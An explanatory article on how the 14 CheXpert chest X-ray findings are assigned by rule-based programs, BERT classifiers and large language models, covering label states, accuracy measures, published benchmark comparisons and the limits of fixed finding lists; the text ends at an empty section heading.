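# Labelling chest X-rays with language models: accuracy, fixed finding lists and the clinical risk of errors

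## The 14 CheXpert findings and the two ways of assigning them

A chest X-ray shows the heart, lungs, airways, blood vessels and bones of the chest. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, normally describes it in a short written report. Researchers and hospitals often want that description reduced to a fixed list of findings with a value for each, so that a computer can count, sort and compare thousands of examinations. A finding is any abnormality or object visible on the X-ray, such as fluid around a lung or a breathing tube. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the most commonly used list, which has 14 entries, together with a large dataset from Stanford Hospital.

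A program can fill in the list from the radiologist's report (report labelling) or from the X-ray itself (image labelling). Large language models (LLMs), which read and write text, now do report labelling. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images as well as text, attempt image labelling. Both tasks produce the same 14 values, so their results are easy to confuse, but identifying a collapsed lung from a sentence in a report is much easier than identifying one on an X-ray.

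### The X-ray, the report and the uses of labels

An X-ray machine sends a short burst of radiation through the chest onto a detector. Bone absorbs much of it and looks white, soft tissue looks grey, and air looks black (Radiological Society of North America and American College of Radiology, *Chest X-ray*, 2024). Healthy lung is mostly air and so looks dark, and much of a radiologist's work on the lungs is explaining white areas that should not be there. A technologist usually takes one view from the back and one from the side. For patients who cannot stand, staff can bring a portable machine to the bed. No labelling method can identify a condition that the image does not show. Small cancers may not show up, and a blood clot in the lungs cannot be seen.

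The two bodies' companion guide, *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report* (2024), lists the usual parts of the report: the type of examination, the reason for it, any earlier images, the technique, "Findings" and "Impression". The last two matter for labelling. "Findings" describes what the radiologist saw, region by region. "Impression" gives the most important points, their possible causes and any advice on follow-up. Radiologists hedge in both sections because one shadow can have several causes. They also leave things out, and when a report doesn't mention a region, the radiologist has usually looked and seen no problem worth passing on.

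Demand for labels came first from people building image models, who need very large numbers of labelled X-rays and cannot afford to have radiologists label them all by hand. It is cheaper to take the labels from the existing reports. Until recently, each such project had to train its own language model (Flanders, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*), but an LLM needs only a suitable prompt. Labels taken from reports are also used to test image models. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* describes one such test on 259,361 X-rays from a Boston veterans' health system, with labels that a program had taken from the reports.

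Labels also have uses closer to patient care. A researcher can search an archive for every X-ray labelled with a collapsed lung. A hospital can move abnormal X-rays to the front of the reading queue (triage), or compare the labels of a finished report with labels from the image and ask for a second look where they differ. An image model's labels can also supply the content of a draft report for a radiologist to check, edit and sign. *RTEX*, a research system for ranking examinations, tagging them and drafting explanatory text, relied on CheXpert labels to separate normal examinations from abnormal ones. A wrong label can do much more harm in a triage queue, where it can delay a patient's treatment, than among 200,000 training examples.

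### The list

A radiologist on the Stanford team reviewed 1,000 reports, and the team chose 14 observations for their frequency and clinical relevance. They followed the standard glossary of the Fleischner Society, a learned society for chest imaging, where it applied. The definitions below draw on the glossary's current edition, Bankier and colleagues (2024), *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging*. For entries the glossary lacks, they draw on *Regular Expression Patterns for CheXpert Disease Labels*, a set of search patterns that adapts the list to children's X-rays. The percentages come from Irvin and colleagues' counts over the 187,641 examinations in their training set.

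| Finding | Plain meaning | Positive | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | No abnormality in the report | 8.9% | 0% |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | Widened central shadow, formed by the heart and the structures between the lungs | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | 12.3% | 3.5% |
| Lung Opacity | Any area of lung that looks whiter than it should, whatever the cause | 49.4% | 2.3% |
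| Lung Lesion | A nodule (up to 30 mm across), a mass (larger) or another localised growth | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Edema | Fluid in the lung tissue | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Consolidation | Fluid or other material in place of the air in part of the lung | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Pneumonia | Infection of the lung | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Atelectasis | Partial or complete collapse of a lung or part of one | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| Pneumothorax | Air between the lung and the chest wall | 9.2% | 1.4% |
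| Pleural Effusion | Excess fluid between the lung and the chest wall | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Pleural Other | Any other abnormality of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, such as thickening | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Fracture | Broken bone, for example a rib | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Support Devices | Tubes, lines and other medical hardware | 56.4% | 0.5% |

The 14 findings include both appearances and diagnoses. "Lung Opacity" describes only an appearance and, according to the glossary, the word does not indicate a cause. "Pneumonia" is a diagnosis, as Irvin and colleagues knew, but they kept it to represent images that suggested infection. A single white patch at the base of a lung can therefore be an opacity, a consolidation and a pneumonia at the same time, so the list has a hierarchy of broader and narrower labels. The counts are consistent with this distinction, since radiologists hedged about pneumonia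 more than three times as often as they affirmed it, but seldom hedged about opacities.

CheXpert groups many kinds of hardware under one label, "Support Devices". Tejani, Ng and colleagues, who labelled reports only for devices, separated four of them: breathing tubes in the windpipe, feeding tubes, central venous catheters and Swan-Ganz catheters, which measure pressures in the heart and lungs.

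### Four label states

Each finding is labelled positive if the radiologist says it is present, negative if the radiologist says it is absent, uncertain if the radiologist hedges or the wording is ambiguous, and blank if the radiologist does not mention it. Irvin and colleagues give "Heart size is stable" as an example of ambiguous wording, since it could describe a normal or an enlarged heart. Data files commonly code these four values as 1, 0, −1 and an empty cell. *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* (Reis, de Paiva and colleagues, 2022) used the same coding when applying the 14 labels to reports in Portuguese. "No Finding" can only be positive or blank.

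In practice, people often reduce the four values to two, and blank usually becomes negative. CheXpert's published counts must already include blanks among the negatives, because positive, uncertain and negative add up to 100% for every finding.

There is less agreement about how to treat the uncertain label. *RoentMod* and *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, which both train image models on these labels, count uncertain as negative. *RTEX* counted it as positive. Irvin and colleagues tried both on their own image model and compared them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding above one without it. For atelectasis, the AUC was 0.858 with uncertain counted as positive and 0.811 with it counted as negative. For consolidation, the figures were 0.899 and 0.932, though that gap may be chance. They explain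 the results by how radiologists write. Radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" tend to think it is there. "Atelectasis versus consolidation" marks both findings uncertain, and when a panel examined such images it often settled on atelectasis alone. A single rule for all 14 findings will therefore be wrong for some of them.

### The dataset and its rule-based labeller

CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford's inpatient and outpatient centres between October 2002 and July 2017. Labelling that many by hand was not feasible, so its developers wrote a three-step, rule-based program that reads the Impression section of each report.

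1. **Find the mentions.** The program searches the text for phrases from a long list, which radiologists compiled to cover the different ways of naming each finding.
2. **Classify each mention.** The program parses the grammar of the sentence and applies rules in a set order: some rules for uncertainty, then rules for negation, then further rules for uncertainty. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. The order matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax". A negation rule would catch the word "exclude" and make the finding negative, so a rule for "cannot exclude" has to run before it.
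3. **Combine the mentions.** One positive mention makes the finding positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain. Failing that, one negative mention makes it negative. A finding with no mention stays blank.

The makers of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 X-rays from a Boston hospital, also ran the Stanford labeller on their reports, as Tayebi Arasteh, Misera and colleagues (2024) note in *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining*. Two of the most heavily used datasets in the field therefore share the same labelling rules and any errors those rules produce. The 14 labels are still used for newer models that combine images and text. *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning*, for example, describes experiments with them on 40,921 pairs of X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR.

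An invented report shows the three steps at work:

> Bibasilar opacities, may represent atelectasis or early pneumonia. No pneumothorax. Endotracheal tube in place.

"Bibasilar" means at the bases of both lungs, and an endotracheal tube is a breathing tube in the windpipe. The first step picks out five mentions: opacities, atelectasis, pneumonia, pneumothorax and the tube. The second step labels atelectasis and pneumonia uncertain because of "may represent", and pneumothorax negative because of "no". Only the cause of the opacities is in doubt, not their presence, so they match no uncertainty or negation rule and are labelled positive, as is the tube. Each finding has at most one mention, so the third step has no repeated mentions to combine.

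| Finding | State | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Blank | The report contains an abnormality |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | Blank | No mention |
| Cardiomegaly | Blank | No mention |
| Lung Opacity | Positive | "Bibasilar opacities" |
| Lung Lesion | Blank | No mention |
| Edema | Blank | No mention |
| Consolidation | Blank | No mention |
| Pneumonia | Uncertain | "may represent … early pneumonia" |
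| Atelectasis | Uncertain | "may represent atelectasis" |
| Pneumothorax | Negative | "No pneumothorax" |
| Pleural Effusion | Blank | No mention |
| Pleural Other | Blank | No mention |
| Fracture | Blank | No mention |
| Support Devices | Positive | "Endotracheal tube in place" |

This ordinary report leaves nine of the 14 values blank. Whether the patient counts as a pneumonia case in a yes-or-no dataset depends on the convention for uncertain labels.

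### Measuring accuracy

Evaluators score a labeller by comparing its output with a reference standard, the labels they take as correct. Suppose a labeller checks 100 X-rays for pleural effusion, and the finding is present in 20 of them according to the reference standard.

| | Effusion present | Effusion absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller assigned it | 16 | 8 (false positives) | 24 |
| Labeller did not assign it | 4 (misses) | 72 | 76 |
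| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts.

| Measure | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of present findings that the labeller assigned | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of absent findings that it left unassigned | 72 / 80 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of assigned findings that are really present | 16 / 24 = 67% |
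| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV | 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity | (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be | (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65 |

Kappa counts only the agreement above what chance would produce. The labeller and the reference standard agree on 88 of the 100 X-rays. But the labeller marks the finding as present on 24% of the X-rays and the reference standard on 20%, so even if their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 65.6% of cases. A program that always answered "absent" would be right on 80 of the 100 X-rays, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its kappa 0.

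PPV and F1 depend heavily on prevalence, the share of examined patients who have the finding. Both fall as a finding gets rarer, even if the labeller is no worse. A program that always answered "present" would score an F1 of 0.33 on the 100 X-rays above, and 0.67 if half the patients had an effusion. Prevalence differs widely between hospitals. "No Finding" is positive for 9% of the Stanford examinations and 71% of the images in the Brazilian dataset, so an F1 or PPV measured on one does not apply to the other.

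Irvin and colleagues tested their rule-based labeller on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled from the text. Its F1, averaged over the findings, was 0.948 for detecting mentions of a finding, 0.899 for recognising negation and 0.770 for recognising uncertainty. For recognising uncertainty about lung opacity, it was only 0.286.

### Why a correct report label can be a wrong image label

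All of those scores are for labelling reports. The reference standard was two people's interpretation of the text, which they could give without seeing the X-rays. CheXpert also has labels that radiologists made by hand from the images. Three radiologists labelled 200 examinations this way, and for a test set of 500, the majority vote of five radiologists decides each finding. "Accuracy on CheXpert" can therefore mean agreement with labels taken from the reports or from the images.

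Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, measured how far labels taken from reports differ from labels taken from images. For the 500 test examinations, they scored the labels a radiologist gave after reading only the Impression against the five radiologists' vote on the images. They counted blank labels as negative and scored uncertain labels both as favourably and as unfavourably as possible. Over the eight findings common enough to evaluate, average F1 was between 0.47 and 0.56 and average kappa between 0.31 and 0.43. Board-certified radiologists assigned both sets of labels, so errors by labelling software can't explain the disagreement.

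Agreement was highest for support devices, with a kappa of 0.74, as expected for objects that are easy to see and that radiologists routinely mention. Lung opacity shows why kappa should be reported alongside F1. Its F1 was 0.68 to 0.69, but 264 of the 500 images had an opacity, so answering "present" every time would also have scored 0.69. The kappa of 0.40 shows that the report labels carried some information, though not a great deal.

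Part of the disagreement comes from different instructions. Labellers of reports were to mark only the most specific finding, while labellers of images judged each finding separately. More of it comes from the information each person had. In 101 of the 500 examinations, the heart looked enlarged on the image but the report label was negative. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists often do not mention a large heart unless it has changed. The reverse happened with edema. A radiologist who knows the earlier X-rays writes "decreased pulmonary edema", which makes edema positive in the report, while a colleague who sees only today's image finds too little edema to mark it. Sometimes the report is wrong. In one case the radiologist had not mentioned a pleural effusion that was present, so even a labeller that read the text perfectly would record no effusion.

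## How language models label a written report, and how accurately

The scores below are all for report labelling, normally with a person's reading of the same report as the reference standard.

### From report to record

Chest X-ray reports are short enough for an LLM to process in full, whereas CheXpert's rules apply only to the Impression section. *Ran Score* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a median length of 75 words in a sample of 6,300 reports from MIMIC-CXR.

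Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, used a prompt that listed the CheXpert findings other than "No Finding". They instructed the model to use only those findings, to return an empty list if none applied, and to reason first from phrases in the report. They also included one worked example, in which the report describes a breathing tube, a line in a vein and a feeding tube without using the words "support devices". The sample answer assigns Support Devices and cites the three phrases. Labellers constantly have to make this kind of translation, because radiologists name what they see and seldom use the category name on the list.

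Language models label reports more accurately when the prompt explains each finding instead of only naming it. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024) describes MAPLEZ, a labeller built on an open model with 70 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). The paper compares prompts that give only the name of each finding with prompts that add synonyms and subtypes based on the CheXpert rules. On 200 reports from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the fuller prompts raised average F1 from 0.888 to 0.914, and F1 for consolidation from 0.604 to 0.951.

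Adding labelled example reports to the prompt helps small models most. Dorfner, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Open-Source There Yet?*, tested prompts with and without such examples, chosen so that each finding was positive in at least one. On 500 reports from Massachusetts General Hospital, four examples raised the average F1 of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.743 to 0.844. GPT-4 scored 0.921 without examples and 0.917 with them.

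Most prompts cover all the findings at once, but MAPLEZ prompts the model about one at a time because its developers got more precise answers that way. It covers location and severity only if the finding is present or uncertain. The developers kept most answers to a few words because letting the model reason at length about 13 findings in each of 227,827 reports would have taken too much computing time.

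The model returns its answer as a structured record, usually in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read. For the invented report with the bibasilar opacities, a record in the style of Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChestPheNoT*, would look like this, except that theirs also quotes the words that support each label:

```
[{"label": "Lung Opacity",    "status": "present"},
 {"label": "Atelectasis",     "status": "uncertain"},
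 {"label": "Pneumonia",       "status": "uncertain"},
 {"label": "Pneumothorax",    "status": "absent"},
 {"label": "Support Devices", "status": "present"}]
```

Findings that do not appear in the record are blank.

A program then parses the record into label states, and a parsing error can turn a correct reading into a wrong label. Some of the models that Dorfner and colleagues tested wrote "Possible", "Suspect" or "Uncertain" instead of a permitted answer. The evaluators counted "Maybe" as "Yes", but their program converted any answer off the permitted list to "No". Qwen1.5-72B wrote "Possible" for pneumonia 30 times, and its F1 for pneumonia was only 0.500. Restricting the output to the permitted values would have prevented these off-list answers.

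An answer in the correct format can still lose information. *GreenRFM* (2026), a project that labels chest CT reports, prompts the model to answer 1 if a finding is present, 0 if it is absent and −1 if the report is ambiguous or lacks information. The software accepts only answers with valid syntax, but a −1 doesn't show whether the report was uncertain about the finding or didn't mention it.

Many labellers then run the same prompt several times and take a vote. Wei and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both use five runs. Yu and colleagues keep a finding only if at least three runs give it the same state. If two runs label pneumonia uncertain, two label it present and one labels it absent, the finding is left out of the record, as if the radiologist had never mentioned it. Voting removes random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time. Voting among different models can correct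 more errors, because they tend to be weak on different findings. Dorfner and colleagues combined three open models this way and got an average F1 of 0.893, compared with 0.875 for the best of the three alone.

### From rules to language models

CheXpert's rules improved on NegBio, an earlier rule-based program that supplied the labels for the NIH's ChestX-ray14 dataset. Those labels later proved much less accurate than first reported, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*. Rules fail on wording that their writers did not foresee. For example, *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that CheXpert's rules missed the uncertainty in "cannot be entirely excluded", marked a fracture as positive in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", and missed misspellings such as "cariomegaly".

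CheXbert replaced the rules with BERT, a type of language model that classifies text but does not write it. Smit and colleagues first trained it to reproduce the CheXpert labeller's output on about 190,000 Stanford reports. They then trained it on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists, plus a copy of each that software had reworded by translating it into German and back. After the first stage alone, the model handled the phrases above correctly, although the CheXpert labeller did not. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, the finished CheXbert had an average F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for CheXpert and 0.805 for one radiologist scored against another. Those scores date from 2020, but CheXbert is still the benchmark for newer labellers.

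LLMs made it possible to label reports without that training. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues recount that a first test in 2023 found Vicuna, an open model that hospitals can run on their own computers, about as good as rule-based labellers. GPT-4 did better, but it runs on outside servers, and many hospitals cannot send patient reports to them. The MIMIC-CXR data agreement similarly allows researchers to use cloud models only in a particular setup.

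A small model can be trained on labels produced by a large one. For CheX-GPT, Gu and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 50,000 MIMIC-CXR reports for 13 findings, then trained a BERT model on those labels. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes a labeller made by a similar method. Wei and colleagues used 2,000 reports labelled by GPT-4o to train three small LLMs. Training raised the F1 of one of them, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from 0.445 to 0.809 on another 1,000 reports, with GPT-4o's labels as the reference. On reports that people had labelled, the trained model nearly matched GPT-4o.

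Training on bare labels made Llama stop giving reasons and return only the list of findings. Wei and colleagues added a second stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct labels and reasoning that did more than repeat them. This restored part of the model's ability to explain its labels.

### Why scores from different papers do not compare

Three groups have scored CheXbert on almost the same MIMIC-CXR reports. Smit and colleagues used 687 reports, as did Abdullah and Kim (2025) in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, and Yu and colleagues used 685 of them.

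| Scored by | What the score counts | CheXbert | CheXpert rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smit and colleagues | F1 for positive, negative and uncertain, weighted by frequency, then averaged over 14 findings | 0.798 | 0.743 |
| Abdullah and Kim | Same description | 0.905 | 0.886 |
| Yu and colleagues | F1 for positive labels only, pooled over 13 findings | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Yu and colleagues | F1 averaged over the three states, only where the reference standard gives a state | 0.948 | 0.782 |

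The first two rows give the same measure but differ by more than 0.1. The clearest clue to the reason is CheXbert's score for "Pleural Other", a rare finding, which is 0.53 in the first and 0.96 in the second. Abdullah and Kim's calculation probably gives credit for reports that do not mention the finding.

Training on the test reports may be another reason for the higher scores. Smit and colleagues trained CheXbert on 1,000 hand-labelled reports and kept the 687 for testing, but Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues put its hand-labelled training set at 1,687 reports, exactly the sum of the two. If the version that other researchers run was trained on the 687 reports, its later scores on them are too high.

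Comparisons across papers can mislead. Zhang and colleagues report that their prompted model beat CheXbert by 15.7 points of F1, but they took the CheXbert figures from Smit and colleagues' 2020 paper, which used different reports and a different measure.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, can also be misleading, because most findings are absent from most reports. Wei and colleagues had people label 100 MIMIC-CXR reports, which contained an average of 1.93 positive findings out of a possible 13. A program that always returned an empty list would be 85% accurate on these reports.

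A labeller can be highly accurate and still miss most cases of a rare finding. Zhang and colleagues worked with six radiologists to improve a prompt for Qwen3-14B, studying the model's errors and adding synonyms and examples. Average F1 over their findings, a longer list than CheXpert's, rose from 0.753 to 0.956, while accuracy rose only from 96.9% to 98.8%. For pneumothorax, the first prompt was 98.3% accurate on 300 reports but found only 29% of the cases, which is consistent with catching two out of seven. A program that always answered "absent" would have been 97.7% accurate. The missed reports described signs of a collapsed lung, such as a visible pleural line, without naming the condition. The final scores are probably too high, because the group tuned and tested the prompt on the same 300 reports and excluded uncertain cases.

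A pooled F1 can overstate accuracy in the same way. Dorfner and colleagues report a pooled F1 of 0.861 for the CheXpert rules at Massachusetts General, but the rules' highest F1 for any single finding there was 0.856. An F1 pooled over positive labels always lies between the lowest and highest individual scores, so this one must also count correct negatives. For their study, the average over findings is more informative.

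### Head-to-head tests

*Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024), by Samantha Santomartino and colleagues in *Radiology*, is the broadest comparison of different kinds of labeller. The tools it compared included RadReportAnnotator, which uses deep learning, and cTAKES, which combines rules with machine learning. Three radiologists labelled 692 MIMIC-CXR reports, selected for a balance of age, sex, race and ethnicity, and all 3,665 reports in a collection from Indiana University.

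| Labeller | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | Accuracy, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| CheXpert rules | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| RadReportAnnotator | 92.2% | 82.9% |
| cTAKES | 88.7% | 84.7% |

GPT-4's lead over the rules is under two points on both sets, and on MIMIC-CXR the two were not scored on the same number of reports. CheXpert's score there covers 9,688 labels, or 14 for each of 692 reports, while GPT-4's covers 7,336 labels from only 524 reports. If the missing reports were harder than average, GPT-4's real lead could be smaller or absent. The scores also measure accuracy, so much of each comes from findings that the reports don't mention.

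Dorfner and colleagues found a much wider gap when they averaged F1 over 13 findings at Massachusetts General. Two medical students labelled the reports, and a radiologist settled their disagreements. GPT-4 scored 0.921, CheXbert 0.755 and the CheXpert rules 0.689. The open models Llama 2 70B and Qwen1.5-72B reached 0.871 and 0.875 with sample reports in the prompt.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues could not reproduce the finding that open models beat CheXbert. When they ran Dorfner and colleagues' prompt on 350 MIMIC-CXR reports, it scored 0.903, compared with 0.939 for CheXbert and 0.936 for their own MAPLEZ. The two groups may have used different models, though. Dorfner and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 2 70B, while Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues name the version without chat training, which follows instructions less reliably. The hospital also matters, since CheXbert's worst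 results came from Massachusetts General.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also reviewed 20 of MAPLEZ's mistakes on edema. MAPLEZ missed some cases where the radiologist wrote "vascular congestion" or hedged with "minimal if any". It wrongly labelled edema as present when a report described "interval resolution of edema", which means that the edema has gone, and when a patient had a history of it. In a few cases the reference standard was wrong.

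Small models can do well if they have been trained for the task. Abdullah and Kim's labeller, which they call GPT-based, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen1.5-0.5B, a model with under half a billion parameters. Its average F1 on the 687 MIMIC-CXR reports was 0.901, against 0.905 for CheXbert, a difference that could easily be chance (P = .35). It beat the CheXpert rules, which scored 0.886. Abdullah and Kim argue that LLMs have an advantage because they can read much longer texts than BERT, which stops at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The median report here has 75 words, so that limit rarely matters. Their model got worse when they lengthened the input by adding similar reports.

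Yu and colleagues built ChestPheNoT, the most recent of these labellers, by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 22,000 MIMIC-CXR reports that CheXbert had labelled. They then used reinforcement learning to reward agreement with those labels and a valid format. A model could get the format reward by always returning an empty record, so they gave no reward for an empty record when the report had findings.

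The models were tested on three sets of reports that people had labelled. The second and third sets use the MAPLEZ label scheme, which merges some of the CheXpert findings. The scores are F1 for positive labels, as percentages.

| Labeller | 685 MIMIC-CXR reports | 350 MIMIC-CXR reports, MAPLEZ scheme | 200 NIH reports, MAPLEZ scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 88.1 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| CheXpert rules | 83.6 | 70.9 | 78.6 |
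| ChestPheNoT, 3 billion | 84.2 | 81.3 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 69.0 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 56.5 | 59.1 | 54.1 |

The last row shows the model that ChestPheNoT started from, given a prompt and one worked example instead of training. Training added 28 points on the first set. A prompted model needs to be much larger to compete. Qwen2.5-72B, which has 24 times as many parameters as ChestPheNoT, scored 82.4 and 81.4 on the second and third sets. Sabour, Chu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Mind the Evaluation Gap*, where a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model matched a prompted 72-billion-parameter model on reports whose labels radiologists had verified.

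ChestPheNoT scored below CheXbert on the first set, whose reports come from the same hospital as its own training data. On the NIH reports it led by 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.7), although CheXbert was its only source of label information. Without reinforcement learning it scored 82.3, slightly below CheXbert, so the whole lead came from that step. Yu and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run could give a somewhat different margin.

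### Why "uncertain" is the weakest state

All the labellers that Yu and colleagues examined state by state were worst at recognising uncertainty, on all three sets. This weakness predates LLMs, as the CheXpert rules also had their lowest F1 on uncertainty. The labeller that Reis and colleagues used on Brazilian reports did too, for several common findings. For pleural effusion, its F1 was 0.992 on negation and 0.308 on uncertainty.

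One cause is a shortage of examples, since only 9.8% of the labels ChestPheNoT was trained on were uncertain. The uncertain label also covers a wide range of language, from "may represent" to "cannot be entirely excluded", while a radiologist who rules something out usually writes "no".

The larger difficulty is that people do not agree on what "uncertain" means. A radiologist who writes "possible effusion" is unsure whether the patient has one, but a radiologist who calls the heart size stable may have no doubt about it. CheXpert labels both as uncertain. MAPLEZ separates them into "uncertain" and "stable", but Yu and colleagues merged them again for their tests, and about two thirds of the phrases that ChestPheNoT cited for uncertain findings were ones like "stable" or "unchanged". When two people labelled 100 reports for Wei and colleagues, their kappa was 0.88, and most of their disagreements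 concerned uncertain findings.

Both labellers scored much lower on the NIH reports than on the first MIMIC-CXR set. Averaged over the three states, ChestPheNoT's F1 fell from 89.8 to 58.7 and CheXbert's from 94.8 to 56.9. Uncertain findings made up 13% of the reference labels in the MIMIC-CXR set and 26% in the NIH reports.

Most headline figures don't measure how well a labeller handles hedged findings. Zhang and colleagues left uncertain cases out, Wei and colleagues scored only findings that were definitely present, and Dorfner and colleagues counted "Maybe" as "Yes" in their main results. A labeller with an F1 above 0.9 on such a test may still handle hedged findings badly. For pneumonia, these are most of the cases that matter, because radiologists hedge about it more often than they affirm it.

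### Other hospitals, older patients and children

Hospitals use different vocabulary, and a labeller can lose much of its accuracy on one finding while its average barely changes. In Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' tests, CheXbert's overall F1 was 0.939 on MIMIC-CXR reports and 0.906 on NIH reports, but for consolidation it dropped from 0.892 to 0.551. MAPLEZ scored 0.951 on the same NIH reports with synonyms in the prompt and 0.604 without them, so local wording probably caused CheXbert's drop.

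At Massachusetts General, Dorfner and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.424 for CheXbert on cardiomegaly and 0.570 on support devices, both common findings. GPT-4 scored 0.946 and 0.891 on the same findings. An LLM has seen many ways of writing about the heart, so it depends less on one hospital's wording than a classifier like CheXbert, which was trained on 1,000 hand-labelled reports from Stanford.

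A prompt tuned on one set of reports can also be less accurate on another. Zhang and colleagues applied a prompt they had tuned on MIMIC-CXR, unchanged, to 150 Chinese reports from a teaching hospital and its affiliated community hospitals. Qwen3-14B was at least 95% accurate on 16 of 21 findings, but only 89.3% accurate on lung opacity and on pneumonia. Other models lost more accuracy with the same prompt. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on lung opacity fell from 94.0% to 69.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 93.7% to 76.0%.

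Santomartino and colleagues found that, within a single hospital, error rates varied with the patient's age for all four tools, except RadReportAnnotator on MIMIC-CXR. CheXpert, RadReportAnnotator and cTAKES made the most errors on patients over 80, 15.8% on average. GPT-4 did worst on patients aged 60 to 80, with 8.3%. This is probably because older patients have more disease, so their reports mention more findings, compare more earlier X-rays and contain fewer of the easy negatives that raise accuracy. An image model trained on these labels learns from worse data about the patients who have the most chest disease. In AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*, the researchers call for checks of this kind before the tools are widely used.

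Almost all the tests above used reports on adults, so there is much less evidence of how accurately labellers work on children's reports. Children's chest X-rays show a different mix of diseases, which radiologists describe in different words. When four commercial text-extraction programs processed the same 95,008 children's reports, one extracted three times as many distinct terms as another. This comparison doesn't give an error rate for the 14 findings, but it suggests that a labeller's accuracy on adults' reports is a poor guide to its accuracy on children's.

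### Newer models

Published tests on chest X-ray reports cover models well behind those now available. The strongest general-purpose models in the comparisons above are GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The prompted model that scored 69.0 in Yu and colleagues' test is a small one from 2024, so its score is evidence about small prompted models and doesn't show the limit of what LLMs can do.

The closest test of a more recent model used CT reports. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT Dataset*, Yamagishi (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 24,434 reports from the public CT-RATE dataset for 18 findings. Another 12 reports got no labels because the cloud provider's content-safety filter blocked them. GPT-5.4's labels matched the dataset's existing ones 96.4% of the time (kappa 0.884). Radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-5.4's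 label in 72.

If those 97 cases are typical, GPT-5.4 was wrong and the old label right for about 0.9% of all labels, while GPT-5.4 was right and the old label wrong for about 2.7%. Neither figure includes labels that both got wrong. Agreement was lowest for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), where the radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 disagreements. CT reports differ from X-ray reports, and the test did not cover the uncertain state because its labels were only yes or no.

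## What a fixed list of findings leaves out

Even a labeller that read every report perfectly would lose information, because it can record only what the 14 labels and four label states allow. The same limits apply to image labelling, however good the model is.

### Labels that nest and overlap

The CheXpert labels form a hierarchy. Lung Opacity includes edema, consolidation, atelectasis and lung lesion, and consolidation includes pneumonia. Enlarged Cardiomediastinum includes cardiomegaly, since a large heart widens the central shadow.

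The published labels do not follow the tree. In Irvin and colleagues' training set, 23,002 examinations are positive for cardiomegaly but only 9,020 for Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, so at least 13,982 have the narrow label without the broad one. The rule-based labeller marks what the radiologist names, and a radiologist who writes "cardiomegaly" has no reason to add that the central shadow is wide. A model that marked both findings on these examinations would get a false positive each time when scored against the published labels.

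Scoring each label separately can also penalise a near miss more than a complete miss. If the reference standard marks a patch as consolidation and the model marks it as pneumonia, the model gets one miss and one false positive, while a model that overlooked the patch gets only the miss. Filling in the broader labels on both sides before scoring is fairer. The first model then matches the reference standard on consolidation and lung opacity, and its only error is the extra pneumonia label.

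### Appearances and diagnoses

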